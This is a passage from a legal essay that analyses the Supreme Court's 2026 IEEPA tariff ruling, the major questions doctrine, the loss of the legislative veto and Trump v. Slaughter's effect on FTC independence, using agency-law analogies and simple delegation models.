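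The Supreme Court held, six to three, that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Roberts wrote the main opinion. Gorsuch and Barrett joined all of it, while Kagan, Jackson and Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined all but the parts that relied on the major questions doctrine. Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented with Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. Thomas added that Congress could give away its whole tariff power because importing is a privilege rather than a right. Gorsuch replied that the Court would still have to decide whether Congress had done so.

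### How Congress usually delegates tariffs

Roberts compared IEEPA with the laws in which Congress had explicitly given Presidents power over tariffs. Each of those laws mentions duties or something similar and sets limits.

| Law | Cap | What must happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff Act of 1930, section 338 | 50% | The President finds that a country discriminates against US trade |
| Trade Expansion Act of 1962, section 232 | No fixed cap on the rate | The Commerce Department investigates and finds a threat to national security |
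| Trade Act of 1974, section 122 | 15%, for 150 days unless Congress extends it | The country has a serious international payments problem |
| Trade Act of 1974, section 201 | 50%, with reductions after a year | A trade commission investigates, holds public hearings and reports |
| Trade Act of 1974, section 301 | No fixed cap on the rate | The US Trade Representative investigates and consults the country concerned |
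| IEEPA, as the government read it | No cap on rate or duration | The President declares an emergency |

Kagan argued that if IEEPA allowed tariffs, a President could escape every limit in the other tariff laws by identifying a foreign threat. She doubted that Congress had meant to undo its own tariff system with the word "regulate".

The same inference applies to a private agent. Suppose a grocer has given a clerk several written permissions to borrow money, each with a limit, and then tells him to "manage deliveries" in an emergency. The clerk could not reasonably conclude that he may now borrow without limit, even if a loan would help with the deliveries.

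Kagan also multiplied the nine verbs by the eleven kinds of dealing to get 99 powers. She found that none of the other 98 raises revenue, so a power to tax imports would be the only one that did. Roberts added that the same phrase covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax. His point is weaker, since a court can read a general word to cover only what the Constitution allows.

Past practice supports the same conclusion. Eight Presidents held office between IEEPA's enactment and 2024, and none of them used it to impose a tariff, even though Presidents had issued about four and a half orders a year under it since 1990.

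This record is better evidence than the EPA's past practice was in *West Virginia v. EPA*, because the Presidents did want tariffs. They imposed tariffs on products from car tyres to washing machines, each time using one of the slower laws. Some may have been avoiding a lawsuit, but an agent who repeatedly uses a slower procedure probably doesn't think the faster one is available.

### Emergencies and the unforeseen

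The government argued that the major questions doctrine should not apply to emergency statutes, because Congress writes them broadly to deal with events it cannot predict. Kagan had made this argument for deliberate breadth about the Clean Air Act, and it seems to fit emergencies even better than pollution.

Roberts rejected the exception, as the Court had done in *Biden v. Nebraska*. He quoted Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". He noted that dozens of IEEPA emergencies were still in force, including the first, which dates from the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago. He also argued that a statute may address major problems without granting every major power its words could be stretched to cover.

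That last argument is stronger than the general suspicion of emergencies. IEEPA leaves the type of threat very open, as an emergency law should, because the Congress of 1977 could not have known which threats would arise. But it lists the President's remedies verb by verb, and Congress could easily have listed tariffs, unlike the EPA's future methods of cutting emissions. The first Congress had enacted a tariff in 1789, and the Congress of 1974 had passed a detailed law on the subject.

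Section 122 also shows how Congress handles urgency when it has tariffs in mind. The President may impose tariffs of up to 15% at once to address a balance-of-payments problem, but he needs Congress's approval to continue them after 150 days. This resembles the old rule that let ships' masters borrow for urgent repairs when they could not reach the owner. But when a trade deficit has lasted for decades, a President has plenty of time to go to Congress.

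### Kavanaugh's case for the broad reading

Kavanaugh's best argument is that Congress "surely" would have chosen other words for IEEPA if it had wanted to exclude tariffs, because courts had recently upheld import charges under similar wording. In 1971 President Nixon imposed a 10% surcharge on most imports. When importers sued, his lawyers defended it under the Trading with the Enemy Act, an older law that also let the President "regulate ... importation". A specialized appeals court upheld the surcharge in 1975. A year later, in *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG, Inc.*, the Supreme Court unanimously held that a power to "adjust the imports" of a product let President Ford charge fees on foreign oil. Neither provision used the word "tariff" or "duty" in granting the power. Congress then put "regulate ... importation" into IEEPA in 1977.

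This argument is strong under agency law. Suppose a clerk reads "look after the shop" to include holding a sale, and the owner hears about it. If the owner then gives the next clerk the same instruction, that clerk has some reason to think sales are allowed. The inference comes from the owner's conduct, so it could hold even if holding a sale is a major decision.

Roberts answered that a single decision by an intermediate court, which had itself stressed the limits of its ruling, did not give the phrase a settled meaning. He also quoted a 1977 report in which a House committee complained that Presidents had turned the older law into something "quite different from what was envisioned in 1917". In the shop example, the committee is like an owner who heard about the sale and complained. Congress nevertheless kept the words, so the report doesn't fully answer Kavanaugh's point. The statute in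 *Algonquin* mentioned duties in nearby text and let the President take such action "as he deems necessary", while IEEPA does neither.

The history also supports a smaller power than the one Trump claimed. Nixon's surcharge lasted less than five months, and he kept it within rates that Congress had authorized. A President could reasonably infer from that precedent a power to impose brief, limited tariffs, but not one to charge 145% indefinitely. The appeals court that heard the tariff case before it reached the Supreme Court did not reject this middle position. It ruled against the tariffs because they were "unbounded in scope, amount, and duration", and only four of its judges went on to say that IEEPA allowed no tariffs at all.

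Kavanaugh's second argument from common sense was that, since everyone agreed IEEPA lets the President block all imports from China, it would be odd if he could not order a $1 tariff on them. Roberts replied that tariffs are different in kind because they raise revenue. That revenue also affects the President's incentives, because an embargo is costly to maintain when it brings the government no money, whereas a tariff brings in money for as long as it lasts. A shop manager may have authority to turn customers away but not to charge them for coming in. But a small tariff is a milder diplomatic tool than an embargo, and Congress may well have wanted Presidents to have milder tools.

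Finally, Kavanaugh objected that the Court had never applied the major questions doctrine to foreign affairs, where Congress usually gives Presidents considerable discretion. Gorsuch accepted that the doctrine might have less force where the President has some constitutional power of his own. According to Lawfare, this distinction depends on the source of the power, not its subject matter. An agent who acts partly on his own authority needs less authority from his principal. But the government had conceded that the President has no authority of his own to impose tariffs in peacetime.

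The limits in the other tariff laws and the record of eight Presidents outweigh Kavanaugh's evidence from the 1970s, but he shows the statute was less one-sided than Kagan's seven-page opinion makes it seem.

### The votes needed to recover a power

A private principal can simply withdraw an agent's authority, but Gorsuch wrote that once the Court reads a doubtful statute as granting a power, Congress may find that power "almost impossible" to retrieve. Amar (2026), in *The future of the Major Questions Doctrine*, treats this as the crucial part of Gorsuch's defence.

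The House of Representatives has 435 members and the Senate has 100. If everyone votes, 218 representatives and 51 senators can pass a bill that grants the President a power, and he can sign it. If a later Congress wants the power back and the President refuses, two-thirds of each chamber must override his veto, which takes 290 representatives and 67 senators. The President therefore keeps the power as long as either 146 representatives or 34 senators support him.

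A grocer in Congress's position would need the clerk's signature to dismiss the clerk, unless two-thirds of the shop's owners overruled him.

The Senate's rules slightly narrow the gap in difficulty between granting a power and taking it back. Most bills need 60 senators to end debate, so granting a power often takes more than simple majorities. Resolutions to end a national emergency follow a faster procedure that avoids the 60-vote requirement, but the president can still veto them.

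In 2019, for example, both chambers voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of the two-thirds it needed. In April 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 48 to end the emergency behind the Canadian tariffs, but that resolution did not become law either. Congress has more success when the President agrees. In 2023, for instance, President Biden signed a resolution ending the Covid-19 emergency.

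### *INS v. Chadha* and the lost right of recall

Congress originally intended emergency powers to be easier to take back. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 let it end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which both chambers must pass but which does not go to the President. So when Congress enacted IEEPA a year later, simple majorities in both chambers could end the powers it granted, even if the President objected. This was a form of legislative veto, which let Congress, or part of it, cancel executive action without passing a law.

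The Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya, had overstayed his visa, and an immigration judge had suspended his deportation. The House vetoed the suspension. The Court held, by seven votes to two, that the House had in effect legislated, because it had changed Chadha's legal rights. Under the Constitution, Congress can do that only by passing a measure in both chambers and presenting it to the President.

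Justice Byron White pointed out in dissent that nearly 200 statutes contained some kind of legislative veto. He thought Congress had relied on the veto to delegate broadly while keeping control. Without it, he argued, Congress would have to choose between writing impossibly detailed laws and surrendering major decisions to the executive.

*Chadha* concerned a veto by one chamber, but the Court's reasoning applied equally to concurrent resolutions, because those also bypass the President. In 1985 Congress amended the National Emergencies Act to require a joint resolution to end an emergency, which the President can veto.

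| Action | House votes | Senate votes | President's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant a power | 218 | 51 | Signs |
| End an emergency, under the 1976 rule | 218 | 51 | None |
| End an emergency today, if the President agrees | 218 | 51 | Signs |
| End an emergency today, if he refuses | 290 | 67 | Vetoes, and Congress overrides |
| Extend a section 122 tariff beyond 150 days | 218 | 51 | Signs |

This history weakens a possible version of Gorsuch's argument, that a sensible Congress would never use vague words to give away a power it could not recover. The Congress of 1977 thought it could recover the power by simple majorities, without asking the President, so it had less reason to be cautious than a Congress that passes a similar law today. Like the parents in Postell's version of the babysitter story, who expected regular reports, it could reasonably give a looser instruction.

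The Court then removed the right of recall and left the grant in place. A judge might want to read the grant more narrowly to restore some of the balance Congress had struck, but that would be repairing the statute rather than finding what Congress meant in 1977. Congress also had a chance to restore the balance in 1985, when it changed the procedure for ending emergencies but left the list of powers alone. Nobody had yet used IEEPA for a tariff, so legislators had little reason to consider that use.

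### Does difficulty of recall justify strict reading?

The veto makes an errand a poor comparison for how Congress and the President deal with each other. A President who can block new instructions is under much less control than a clerk, and the law of agency was not designed for someone in his position.

The same fact may still help Gorsuch's conclusion. The old English and American courts read powers of attorney strictly even though principals could usually revoke them at any time. If those principals deserved that protection, Congress seems to need it more, because it can't revoke a grant as easily.

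Suppose a court thinks there is a probability p that Congress meant to grant a disputed power. If the court wrongly denies the power, Congress can correct the mistake by passing a clearer grant, which the President will be happy to sign, and n is the chance that it does. If the court wrongly allows the power, Congress will probably have to overcome a veto to take it back, and b is the chance that it succeeds. The probability of a lasting mistake is then p(1 − n) if the court reads the statute narrowly and (1 − p)(1 − b) if it reads it broadly.

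With n = 0.5 and b = 0.1, the narrow reading is safer when 0.5p is less than 0.9(1 − p), or when p is below about 0.64. Below that threshold, the court should deny the power even if it thinks the broad reading is somewhat more likely to be right. This rule is stronger than the one in Wake Up To Politics' *Should the Supreme Court Be "Pro-Congress"?*, which describes the doctrine as a presumption that a tie should go to Congress.

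The result depends on Congress being able to correct a narrow reading. If legislators are so divided that they rarely pass anything, n might be only 0.15, which would lower the threshold to about 0.51 and almost eliminate the case for a special rule. The calculation also treats the two mistakes as equally harmful. Wrongly denying a power during a real emergency could do great damage before Congress acts, while wrongly allowing one could let a President govern for years without consent.

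Barrett's objection to obstructing a grant that the Constitution permits applies to the whole practice of reading statutes narrowly to make up for the veto, because a judge who does this sometimes passes over the reading she thinks best. The veto is also part of the Constitution, and the framers knew it would protect Presidents against hostile majorities. A judge who compensates for it is adjusting a balance that the Constitution set.

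Gorsuch's partial answer is that Article I also requires a full legislative process before a power leaves Congress. If a court reads a statute as granting a power that Congress never granted, the power leaves Congress without that process, and the veto then protects the court's mistake instead of a decision by Congress. This is a good reason for judges to be careful with doubtful statutes, but not for them to reject a broad reading they are confident is correct. Barrett is right that a rule requiring them to do so would go beyond interpretation.

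Kagan thought the Court could decide the tariff case by ordinary interpretation, and Barrett also thought the most natural reading excluded tariffs. So neither justice had to decide whether the difficulty of taking back a grant can defeat an otherwise best reading. *West Virginia v. EPA* comes closer to that question, because Kagan thought the ordinary reading there favoured the agency. Vladeck, in *The Gorsuch-Kagan Tariffs Exchange*, defends Kagan against Gorsuch's charge of inconsistency.

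### Congress's other means of control

Congress can influence how a President uses a power even when it cannot take the power back. Gorsuch acknowledged that Congress can use its control over spending and might persuade a President not to veto a bill.

Control over spending is the most forceful of these controls. Congress could forbid officials to use any money to collect a particular tariff, and attach the ban to a bill that funds the rest of the government. The President could veto the bill, but he would lose the funding. That gives a simple majority some bargaining power, although legislators who use it risk shutting down programmes they like. A tariff is harder to stop by withholding money than a subsidy is, because it is cheap to collect and brings money in. The President still can't spend the proceeds unless Congress appropriates them.

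Oversight is weaker. IEEPA requires the President to consult Congress before acting, whenever possible, and to report afterwards, but it does not require him to obtain Congress's consent.

An expiry date is more useful because the power ends unless Congress agrees to extend it. If Congress is divided, a section 122 tariff ends after 150 days, whereas an IEEPA emergency can continue. Under the National Emergencies Act, emergencies lapse each year unless the President renews them, which he can do himself by giving notice, so that deadline gives Congress no leverage.

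Congress is less helpless than Gorsuch suggests, because it can write expiry dates into the powers it grants. It did so in 1974 for the kind of tariff that a President might want in a hurry. A judge who wants to protect Congress from permanent losses of power can learn a good deal from whether a statute contains an expiry date. The lack of one in an older statute needs careful interpretation, because before 1983 legislators could reasonably think that a legislative veto made it unnecessary.

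### After the ruling

On the day of the decision, Trump ordered an end to the IEEPA tariffs and imposed a 10% surcharge under section 122. Customs officials stopped collecting the old tariffs at midnight on February 24 and began collecting the surcharge a minute later, according to Mondaq's *Return Of The Tariffs*. Trump also stressed that the underlying emergencies remained in effect, as reported in the National Law Review's *Post-SCOTUS Tariff Reset* (2026), and said he intended to raise the surcharge to the legal maximum of 15%.

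Kavanaugh had predicted something like this. He wrote that the President had "checked the wrong statutory box" and might be able to justify most of his tariffs under other laws. But the limits in those laws mattered, because Section 122 could not support a tariff of 145%, or any tariff beyond July 24 without Congress's approval.

The government also had to refund importers who had paid the unlawful tariffs. Wiseman (2026) reports in *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall knocked down* that monthly revenue from import taxes fell from a peak of more than $31.4 billion in October 2025 to $22 billion in both March and April. Eight days before the surcharge was due to expire, Congress had not extended it, and Wiseman thought it unlikely to do so with voters unhappy about prices and midterm elections in November.

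Under the government's reading of IEEPA, the tariffs would have stayed in force if Congress did nothing. To get around the new deadline, the administration used section 301, which requires an investigation but no vote in Congress. It had just announced 25% tariffs on some Brazilian goods under that section, and trade lawyers expected larger ones to replace the surcharge before it expired.

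## The Federal Trade Commission and an agent who answers to someone else

IEEPA gives its powers to the President. Most regulatory statutes give power to other officials, such as the EPA's Administrator or the members of a commission, who usually answer to the President. If Barrett's babysitter also took orders from a neighbour who owned shares in the amusement park, the parent would have more reason to worry about how she interpreted "make sure the kids have fun".

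### Commissioners with fixed terms

In 1914, Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and told it to prevent "unfair methods of competition". Congress deliberately kept this phrase broad. The committee that settled the final text reported that nobody could define every unfair practice in advance, because there was "no limit to human inventiveness in this field".

Congress also limited the President's control over who would apply the phrase. According to the dissent in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the President appoints five commissioners with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to one party. They serve staggered seven-year terms, so a new President inherits most of them. The Act let the President remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

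Twelve years later, the Supreme Court cast doubt on such limits. President Wilson had fired Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that an 1876 statute required. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Court held the statute unconstitutional. Chief Justice William Howard Taft reasoned that because a President cannot execute the laws alone, he must be able to remove those "for whom he can not continue to be responsible".

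President Franklin Roosevelt therefore had good reason to think he could fire William Humphrey, a conservative Republican on the FTC who had accused the agency of spreading "Socialistic propaganda". Roosevelt fired him without giving cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and the executor of his estate sued for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court unanimously ruled for the estate. It held that the FTC exercised "no part of the executive power", because its work was partly like a legislature's and partly like a court's. Congress could therefore limit the President's power to fire the commissioners.

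On that view, the FTC was more like an agent sent on an errand than the EPA has ever been. Congress had given it an instruction, and the President could not dismiss a commissioner for interpreting it differently from him. But Presidents still chose the commissioners and influenced the budget, and the FTC's priorities changed from one administration to the next.

Protection from the President did not free the commissioners from politics either. In her 2001 article *Presidential Administration*, Elena Kagan, not yet a justice, observed that such protection tends to "enhance Congress's own authority" over an agency. That authority belongs to the current Congress, which sets next year's budget and may want something quite different from what the Congress of 1914 wanted.

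### *Trump v. Slaughter* and the law now

President Trump nominated Rebecca Slaughter, a Democrat, to the FTC in 2018. In March 2025, during her second term, he fired her and the other Democratic commissioner. He told them their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but accused neither of misconduct.

A federal judge ruled for Slaughter in July. In September the Supreme Court let her dismissal stand while it considered the case. Kagan objected that the President could now "extinguish the agencies' bipartisanship and independence", according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*.

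On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 for Trump. Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives the executive power to one President, and that officers like Slaughter "exercise the President's power, not their own". The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases against businesses and sues them for penalties, all of which he considered executive work. The Court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

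The President may now dismiss an FTC commissioner for any reason. Similar protections against dismissal at dozens of other commissions now look legally precarious, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Supreme Court did not decide whether Congress may still protect the judges of bodies such as the Tax Court, or lower-ranking officers whom department heads appoint.

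The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is an exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld the protection of the bank's governors because of its distinct history. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls the ruling narrow, since the Court faulted the administration for not letting the governor argue her case.

### A condition that the Court removed

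*Slaughter* changed who controls the FTC but left its powers in place. Gorsuch joined the majority, but asked in a concurrence whether Congress would have delegated so much "had it known that the President would come to control them". He worried that although a business out of favour with the White House might survive one hostile agency, the President can now direct several against it at once.

There is good evidence that Congress often treated independence as a condition. Sotomayor's dissent accused the Court of a "bait and switch" and quoted a 1941 history of the commissions, which found that nobody had ever proposed an FTC that was not independent. Within weeks of *Humphrey's Executor*, the House amended the bill that created the National Labor Relations Board so that its members would have the protection the Court had just approved.

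Gorsuch himself mentioned some evidence on the other side. Congress has also given broad powers to agencies whose heads Presidents could always dismiss, and the statute that created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, contains no formal protection from dismissal. So the answer probably varies by statute.

Roberts replied that Congress's wish for independence matters only to severability, the question of whether the rest of a statute survives when a court strikes down part of it. In earlier cases the Court had struck down the protection from removal while leaving the agencies' powers in place.

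Under section 3.09 of the Restatement, an agent's authority ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should realize the principal would no longer consent. If a parent hires a sitter on the understanding that an uncle will have no say, and the uncle then takes charge of the house, the sitter should call the parent before relying on a broad instruction. By that standard, Gorsuch has asked the right question about the FTC. But his argument for reading statutes more narrowly is much weaker for those that put power under the President from the start.

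### Executive Order 14215

Trump had begun to supervise the commissions more closely before the Court ruled. Executive Order 14215, signed in February 2025, requires them to submit significant rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office that presidents have used since 1981 to review the rules of ordinary executive agencies. The order also lets the White House budget director set performance standards for the heads of commissions and adjust how the commissions spend their funds. It exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but not its supervision of banks.

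The order also makes the legal opinions of the President and the Attorney General on what statutes mean "controlling" for every employee of the executive branch. No employee may officially advance a different interpretation, whether in a regulation or in court, without permission.

Large organizations often need a rule like this. A company can't let each manager argue for a different reading of the same contract, so managers usually follow its chief lawyer's reading. But under section 2.02 of the Restatement, an agent must act on a reasonable understanding of what the principal wants. An official who thinks the President has misread a statute must now apply the President's reading or ask to be excused.

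After *Loper Bright*, the President's reading of the law does not bind the courts. His reading matters most where nobody can easily sue, such as when an agency decides not to investigate a company or not to write a rule.

### Agents with more than one principal

Private agents often take orders from more than one person. Under section 3.14 of the Restatement, an agent who acts for several principals in the same matter may be a subagent, an agent for co-principals, or both.

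Under section 3.15, a subagent is someone an agent appoints to do part of the work the agent agreed to do. A builder who has agreed to sell a client's old bricks might hire a dealer to find buyers. The dealer owes duties to both the builder and the client, but the client's instructions come first. If the client wants the bricks to go to a museum and the builder tells the dealer to get the best price, the dealer must respect the client's wish. The builder is responsible to the client for what the dealer does.

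Co-principals have equal standing unless they have agreed otherwise. An agent who receives conflicting orders from them must tell them about the conflict rather than quietly obey the order he prefers, because section 8.11 requires an agent to pass on facts the principal would want to know. If the principals can't agree, he may have to stop work. Section 8.06 requires an agent who acts for both sides of a deal to treat each fairly and disclose his double role.

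Congress gave the power under section 111 of the Clean Air Act directly to the EPA's Administrator, not through the President. That makes it hard to treat the President as the builder and the Administrator as his subagent, though this comparison would explain why the President can choose and dismiss the Administrator while the statute still limits both of them. Congress also did not hire the President and can dismiss him only by impeachment, and he answers to voters for what his officials do.

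The President is not quite a co-principal with Congress. Presidents sign most statutes, and in that sense join in the instruction. But the President who directs the EPA today is rarely the one who signed the statute, and he can't change it on his own. His claim to direct officials comes from Article II of the Constitution, which gives him the executive power and requires him to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". This duty resembles an agent's duty to follow instructions, except that it comes from the Constitution rather than from Congress. If the people are the principal of both branches, as Lawson and Seidman think, Congress and the President are two agents with different tasks, and neither is the other's principal.

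Agency law still helps sort the conflicts. If the President orders an official to do what a statute forbids, the order is unlawful and the official must refuse. If he orders the official to choose one of several options the statute allows, the order does not conflict with Congress's instruction. In most disputes, the President and his critics disagree about which options the statute allows.

### Overseer or decider

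Even when a statute clearly leaves a choice open, someone has to make it. In her 2001 article, Kagan described how President Clinton directed agencies to issue particular rules and then presented the results as his own. She argued that a statute giving power to an executive official should usually be read to let the President direct its use, since Congress knows that such officials work for him. She did not extend this argument to independent commissions because Congress, by protecting their members from removal, had signalled that the President should not direct them.

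Roberts and Gorsuch both quoted Kagan's 2001 article in *Slaughter*, while Kagan dissented. Her dissent is consistent with the article, because in 2001 she was interpreting what Congress had chosen and accepted that Congress could choose to make agencies independent.

The legal scholar Peter Strauss disagreed with her about executive agencies in a 2007 article, *Overseer, or "The Decider"?* He argued that when Congress gives a decision to a named official, the President may ask for explanations, press his views and dismiss the official, but the decision is still the official's to make. The Constitution lets the President require written opinions from the heads of departments about their duties, a power he would hardly need if those duties were already his.

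In 1833, President Andrew Jackson wanted to take the government's deposits out of the Bank of the United States. A statute gave that decision to the Treasury Secretary, William Duane, who refused. Jackson dismissed Duane rather than sign the order himself, and appointed Roger Taney, who stopped the deposits. The Senate censured Jackson and later rejected Taney's nomination.

Strauss's distinction made a difference even though Jackson got what he wanted, because Jackson had to find somebody willing to take responsibility for the decision, and he suffered politically for it. An official who believes the choice is hers may also read the statute more carefully than one who thinks her job is to carry out an order. After *Slaughter*, a President can make the same threat to an FTC commissioner that Jackson made to Duane. Executive Order 14215 goes further on questions of law by making the President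 the decider.

### One text and four positions on power plants

In 2024, the FTC used its authority over "unfair methods of competition" to ban nearly all noncompete agreements, which stop employees from joining a rival firm. A court in Texas blocked the rule, and in September 2025 the commission, under a new chair, dropped its appeal, though Congress had not amended the law.

The record is longer for power plants, where the EPA has taken four positions on the same phrase, "best system of emission reduction".

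| Year | President | EPA's position on existing coal plants | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Obama | The best system includes shifting generation to gas, wind and solar | The Supreme Court suspended the rule in 2016 and rejected its approach in 2022 |
| 2019 | Trump | Only efficiency measures at the plant itself can count | An appeals court struck the rule down in 2021, the Supreme Court reversed that judgment in 2022, and the EPA repealed the rule in 2024 |
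| 2024 | Biden | Plants that will run beyond 2038 should capture 90% of their carbon dioxide | The EPA repealed the limits in 2026 |
| 2026 | Trump | The 2024 limits cost too much and are not feasible | |

Some of these changes would have happened under any President. After *West Virginia v. EPA*, the Biden administration could not revive generation shifting, so it had to look for measures a plant could take on its own site. The cost of carbon capture had also changed. But if the EPA had been responding only to engineering and court decisions, we would not expect it to reverse itself each time the White House changed parties.

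The EPA's only legal explanation for its 2019 rule, as Heinzerling points out, was that section 111 left it no choice, not that it preferred a milder rule. On the same ground, it ruled out emissions trading and the burning of plant material as part of the best system. The D.C. Circuit decided that the statute was not so clear and told the EPA to "interpret the statutory language anew". The court could not uphold the rule on a better ground, because judges may approve an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave.

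That principle resembles an agent's duty to be open with the principal. A clerk who tells the grocer "you forbade me to buy pears", when the real reason is that a new manager dislikes pears, has hidden whose decision it was. Whether or not its reasons in 2026 are good, the EPA presents the repeal as the government's own choice, so voters or members of Congress who dislike it know whom to blame.

### The delegation model with changing Presidents

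In the delegation model from the discussion of the Clean Air Act, the agency's distance from Congress, b, was fixed. Congress's loss was b² if it delegated and σ² if it wrote a fixed rule, so with b = 1 and σ² = 4, delegation was clearly better.

Suppose instead that the President sets the agency's aims, and that Congress thinks b is equally likely to be 1 or 3. The expected loss from delegating is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. This is more than 4, so Congress no longer gains by delegating.

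The average distance in this example is 2. If b were always 2, the loss would be 4, and Congress would be indifferent between delegating and fixing the rule. The extra loss of 1 comes from the changes between Presidents. In general, the expected loss is the square of the average b plus the variance of b. If q is the chance of the more distant President, the loss is 1 + 8q, and Congress should delegate only if q is below 3/8.

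An independent commission can solve this problem even if its members are not especially wise. Suppose that long, staggered terms keep the commissioners' b at 1.5. The loss from delegation is then 2.25, and Congress should delegate. If a court later puts the commission under the President, the loss rises to 5. Congress would have done better with a fixed rule, but the grant is already law. This example illustrates Gorsuch's worry about *Slaughter*.

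The model also shows when a strict reading helps. As before, suppose the shock is −2 or +2 and a court reads the statute to cap the rule's strictness at 2. A negative b means the President wants less protection from pollution than Congress wanted.

| Executive's aim | Congress's expected loss without a cap | Congress's expected loss with a cap of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| b = 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| b = 3 | 9 | 4.5 |
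| b = −3 | 9 | 9 |

If b is equally likely to be 1 or 3, the cap halves the expected loss from 5 to 2.5, and Congress again does better by delegating. But the cap has no effect on a President with b = −3, because he never wants a strict rule. If b alternates between 3 and −3 from one President to the next, the expected loss with the cap is still 6.75. Congress would also need a floor, such as a duty to regulate that courts enforce.

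When Congress passed the Clean Air Act in 1970, it knew that a President would control the EPA. President Nixon had just created the agency, with an Administrator he could dismiss. Congress had less reason then to expect the regular White House review of rules that began in 1981, but the Congress that amended the Act in 1990 had seen nearly a decade of it. A court that reads the Act narrowly because Presidents differ is therefore correcting for presidential control that Congress largely accepted in the Clean Air Act but not in the FTC Act.

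### Ray's defence of the doctrine

In *The Major Questions Doctrine*, Ray, who once headed OIRA, defends the doctrine as a check on Presidents. He argues that the doctrine is good policy because Congress ought to know what powers it is giving away. He does not argue that the doctrine finds the best reading of a statute.

Ray thinks parents are usually comfortable with open-ended instructions because sitters have their own reasons not to stretch them, and he thinks the same is true of agencies. An agency needs Congress for its budget, as well as the goodwill of its staff and the industries it deals with. Its lawyers want judges to trust them in future cases. Most of all, an agency often has nothing to gain from entering a new field. Ray asks why the EPA would want to regulate the stock market, even if it could read the Clean Air Act to cover it.

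Presidents have fewer reasons for restraint. They can veto bills that would punish an agency. Voters hold them responsible for almost every national problem, so when Congress refuses to give a President a new power, he will look for it in an old statute. He may not mind losing in court, since he can tell his supporters that he tried.

Ray then connects this to the doctrine's test of economic and political significance. Presidents take up the biggest issues, so they are most likely to have strained the statute in significant cases. A court could ask directly whether the White House was involved, but officials would then hide its involvement, and a rule's size is harder to hide. Ray notes that Presidents were heavily involved in the rules behind the Court's recent major questions cases, and the tariffs also fit his account.

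This argument from incentives is more convincing than the general claim that officials like power, because Ray explains why the danger is greater in some cases than in others. A rule's size is still an imperfect sign of that danger, since a very large problem also requires a very large rule.

Ray's argument also applies to Presidents who want to do less. A President who promised to end a programme has the same reasons to strain a statute as one who promised to start it, and cares just as little about losing in court. Yet the doctrine restrains only Presidents who want to do more, as Heinzerling objected. And because Ray defends the doctrine as policy, he does not answer Barrett's question of what entitles judges to adopt it.

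### Collins on the President as Congress's agent

In *The President as Agent*, written just after the tariff decision, Collins (2026) treats the President himself as the agent. He sees the major questions doctrine as a limit on a President who acts for Congress, and distinguishes it from the nondelegation doctrine, the rule that Congress may not give away its legislative power. For Collins, the nondelegation doctrine concerns whether the principal gave specific enough directions, and the major questions doctrine concerns whether the agent carried them out faithfully.

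A parent who tells a sitter only "do whatever you like this weekend" has given a careless instruction, and a sitter who takes the children to a hotel has not disobeyed it. The description suits IEEPA, which gives power to the President by name, better than it suits the Clean Air Act. The President must obey Congress's statutes somewhat as an agent obeys instructions, but Congress cannot direct him day by day or replace him, so it lacks a principal's control.

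Collins also thinks the doctrine encourages continuity between administrations. It probably does narrow the range of policies by ruling out some of the most ambitious ones. But this effect is limited, since the EPA kept changing its position on power-plant rules after 2022 within the range that remained.

### Electoral accountability

Defenders of presidential control can reply that the officials answer to the only person the whole country elects. In *Slaughter*, Roberts wrote that when officials answer to the President, people know whom to thank and whom to blame. Kagan had made a similar case in 2001, adding that a President can coordinate agencies and get them to act. She also suggested that courts should defer more to an agency when the President had openly directed its decision. Ray sees the President's involvement as a reason for suspicion, though he concedes that the link to voters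 is an important advantage.

Both can be right, because elections can make an official's choices more legitimate without making them more faithful to the statute. If a shop's customers elected the clerk's supervisor, they might be happier with what the clerk bought, but the grocer would have less reason to believe that the clerk was following the grocer's list.

Accountability is a strong argument for letting the President decide when a statute leaves a real choice, such as how to weigh cheap electricity against clean air, because voters can remove a President but not a career engineer. The argument is much weaker when the dispute is about how far the statute goes. The members of Congress who passed the statute were also elected, and the Constitution gave them, not the President alone, the power to make law. Voters also choose a President on dozens of issues at once, so his victory is weak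 evidence of what they think of section 111.

Sotomayor added that accountability to the President is only one value among several, and that Congress had also wanted stability and impartiality. Roberts thought the Constitution had already settled how to balance these values. If he is right, the accountability argument succeeds, but under that argument officials work for the President within limits set by Congress, unlike the grocer's clerk.

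### The delegate as a trustee

Some scholars think certain officials should not be anybody's agent. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone argued in *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001) that legislatures delegate for two different reasons. One is to save time and use expertise, in which case they want a delegate who shares their aims. The other is to make a promise believable. Politicians who promise low inflation will be tempted to cut interest rates before an election, and investors know it. To be believed, the politicians must hand the decision to someone who isn't tempted and whom they can't easily overrule. Majone compared such a delegate to a trustee.

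A trustee manages property for the benefit of others. A person who has set up an irrevocable trust normally can't tell the trustee what to do with the property. The trustee must follow the terms of the trust but uses her own judgment within them, and courts usually step in only if she abuses that judgment. If a commission were like a trustee, judges would have good reason to respect its broad powers and less reason to guess what Congress would have said about each decision.

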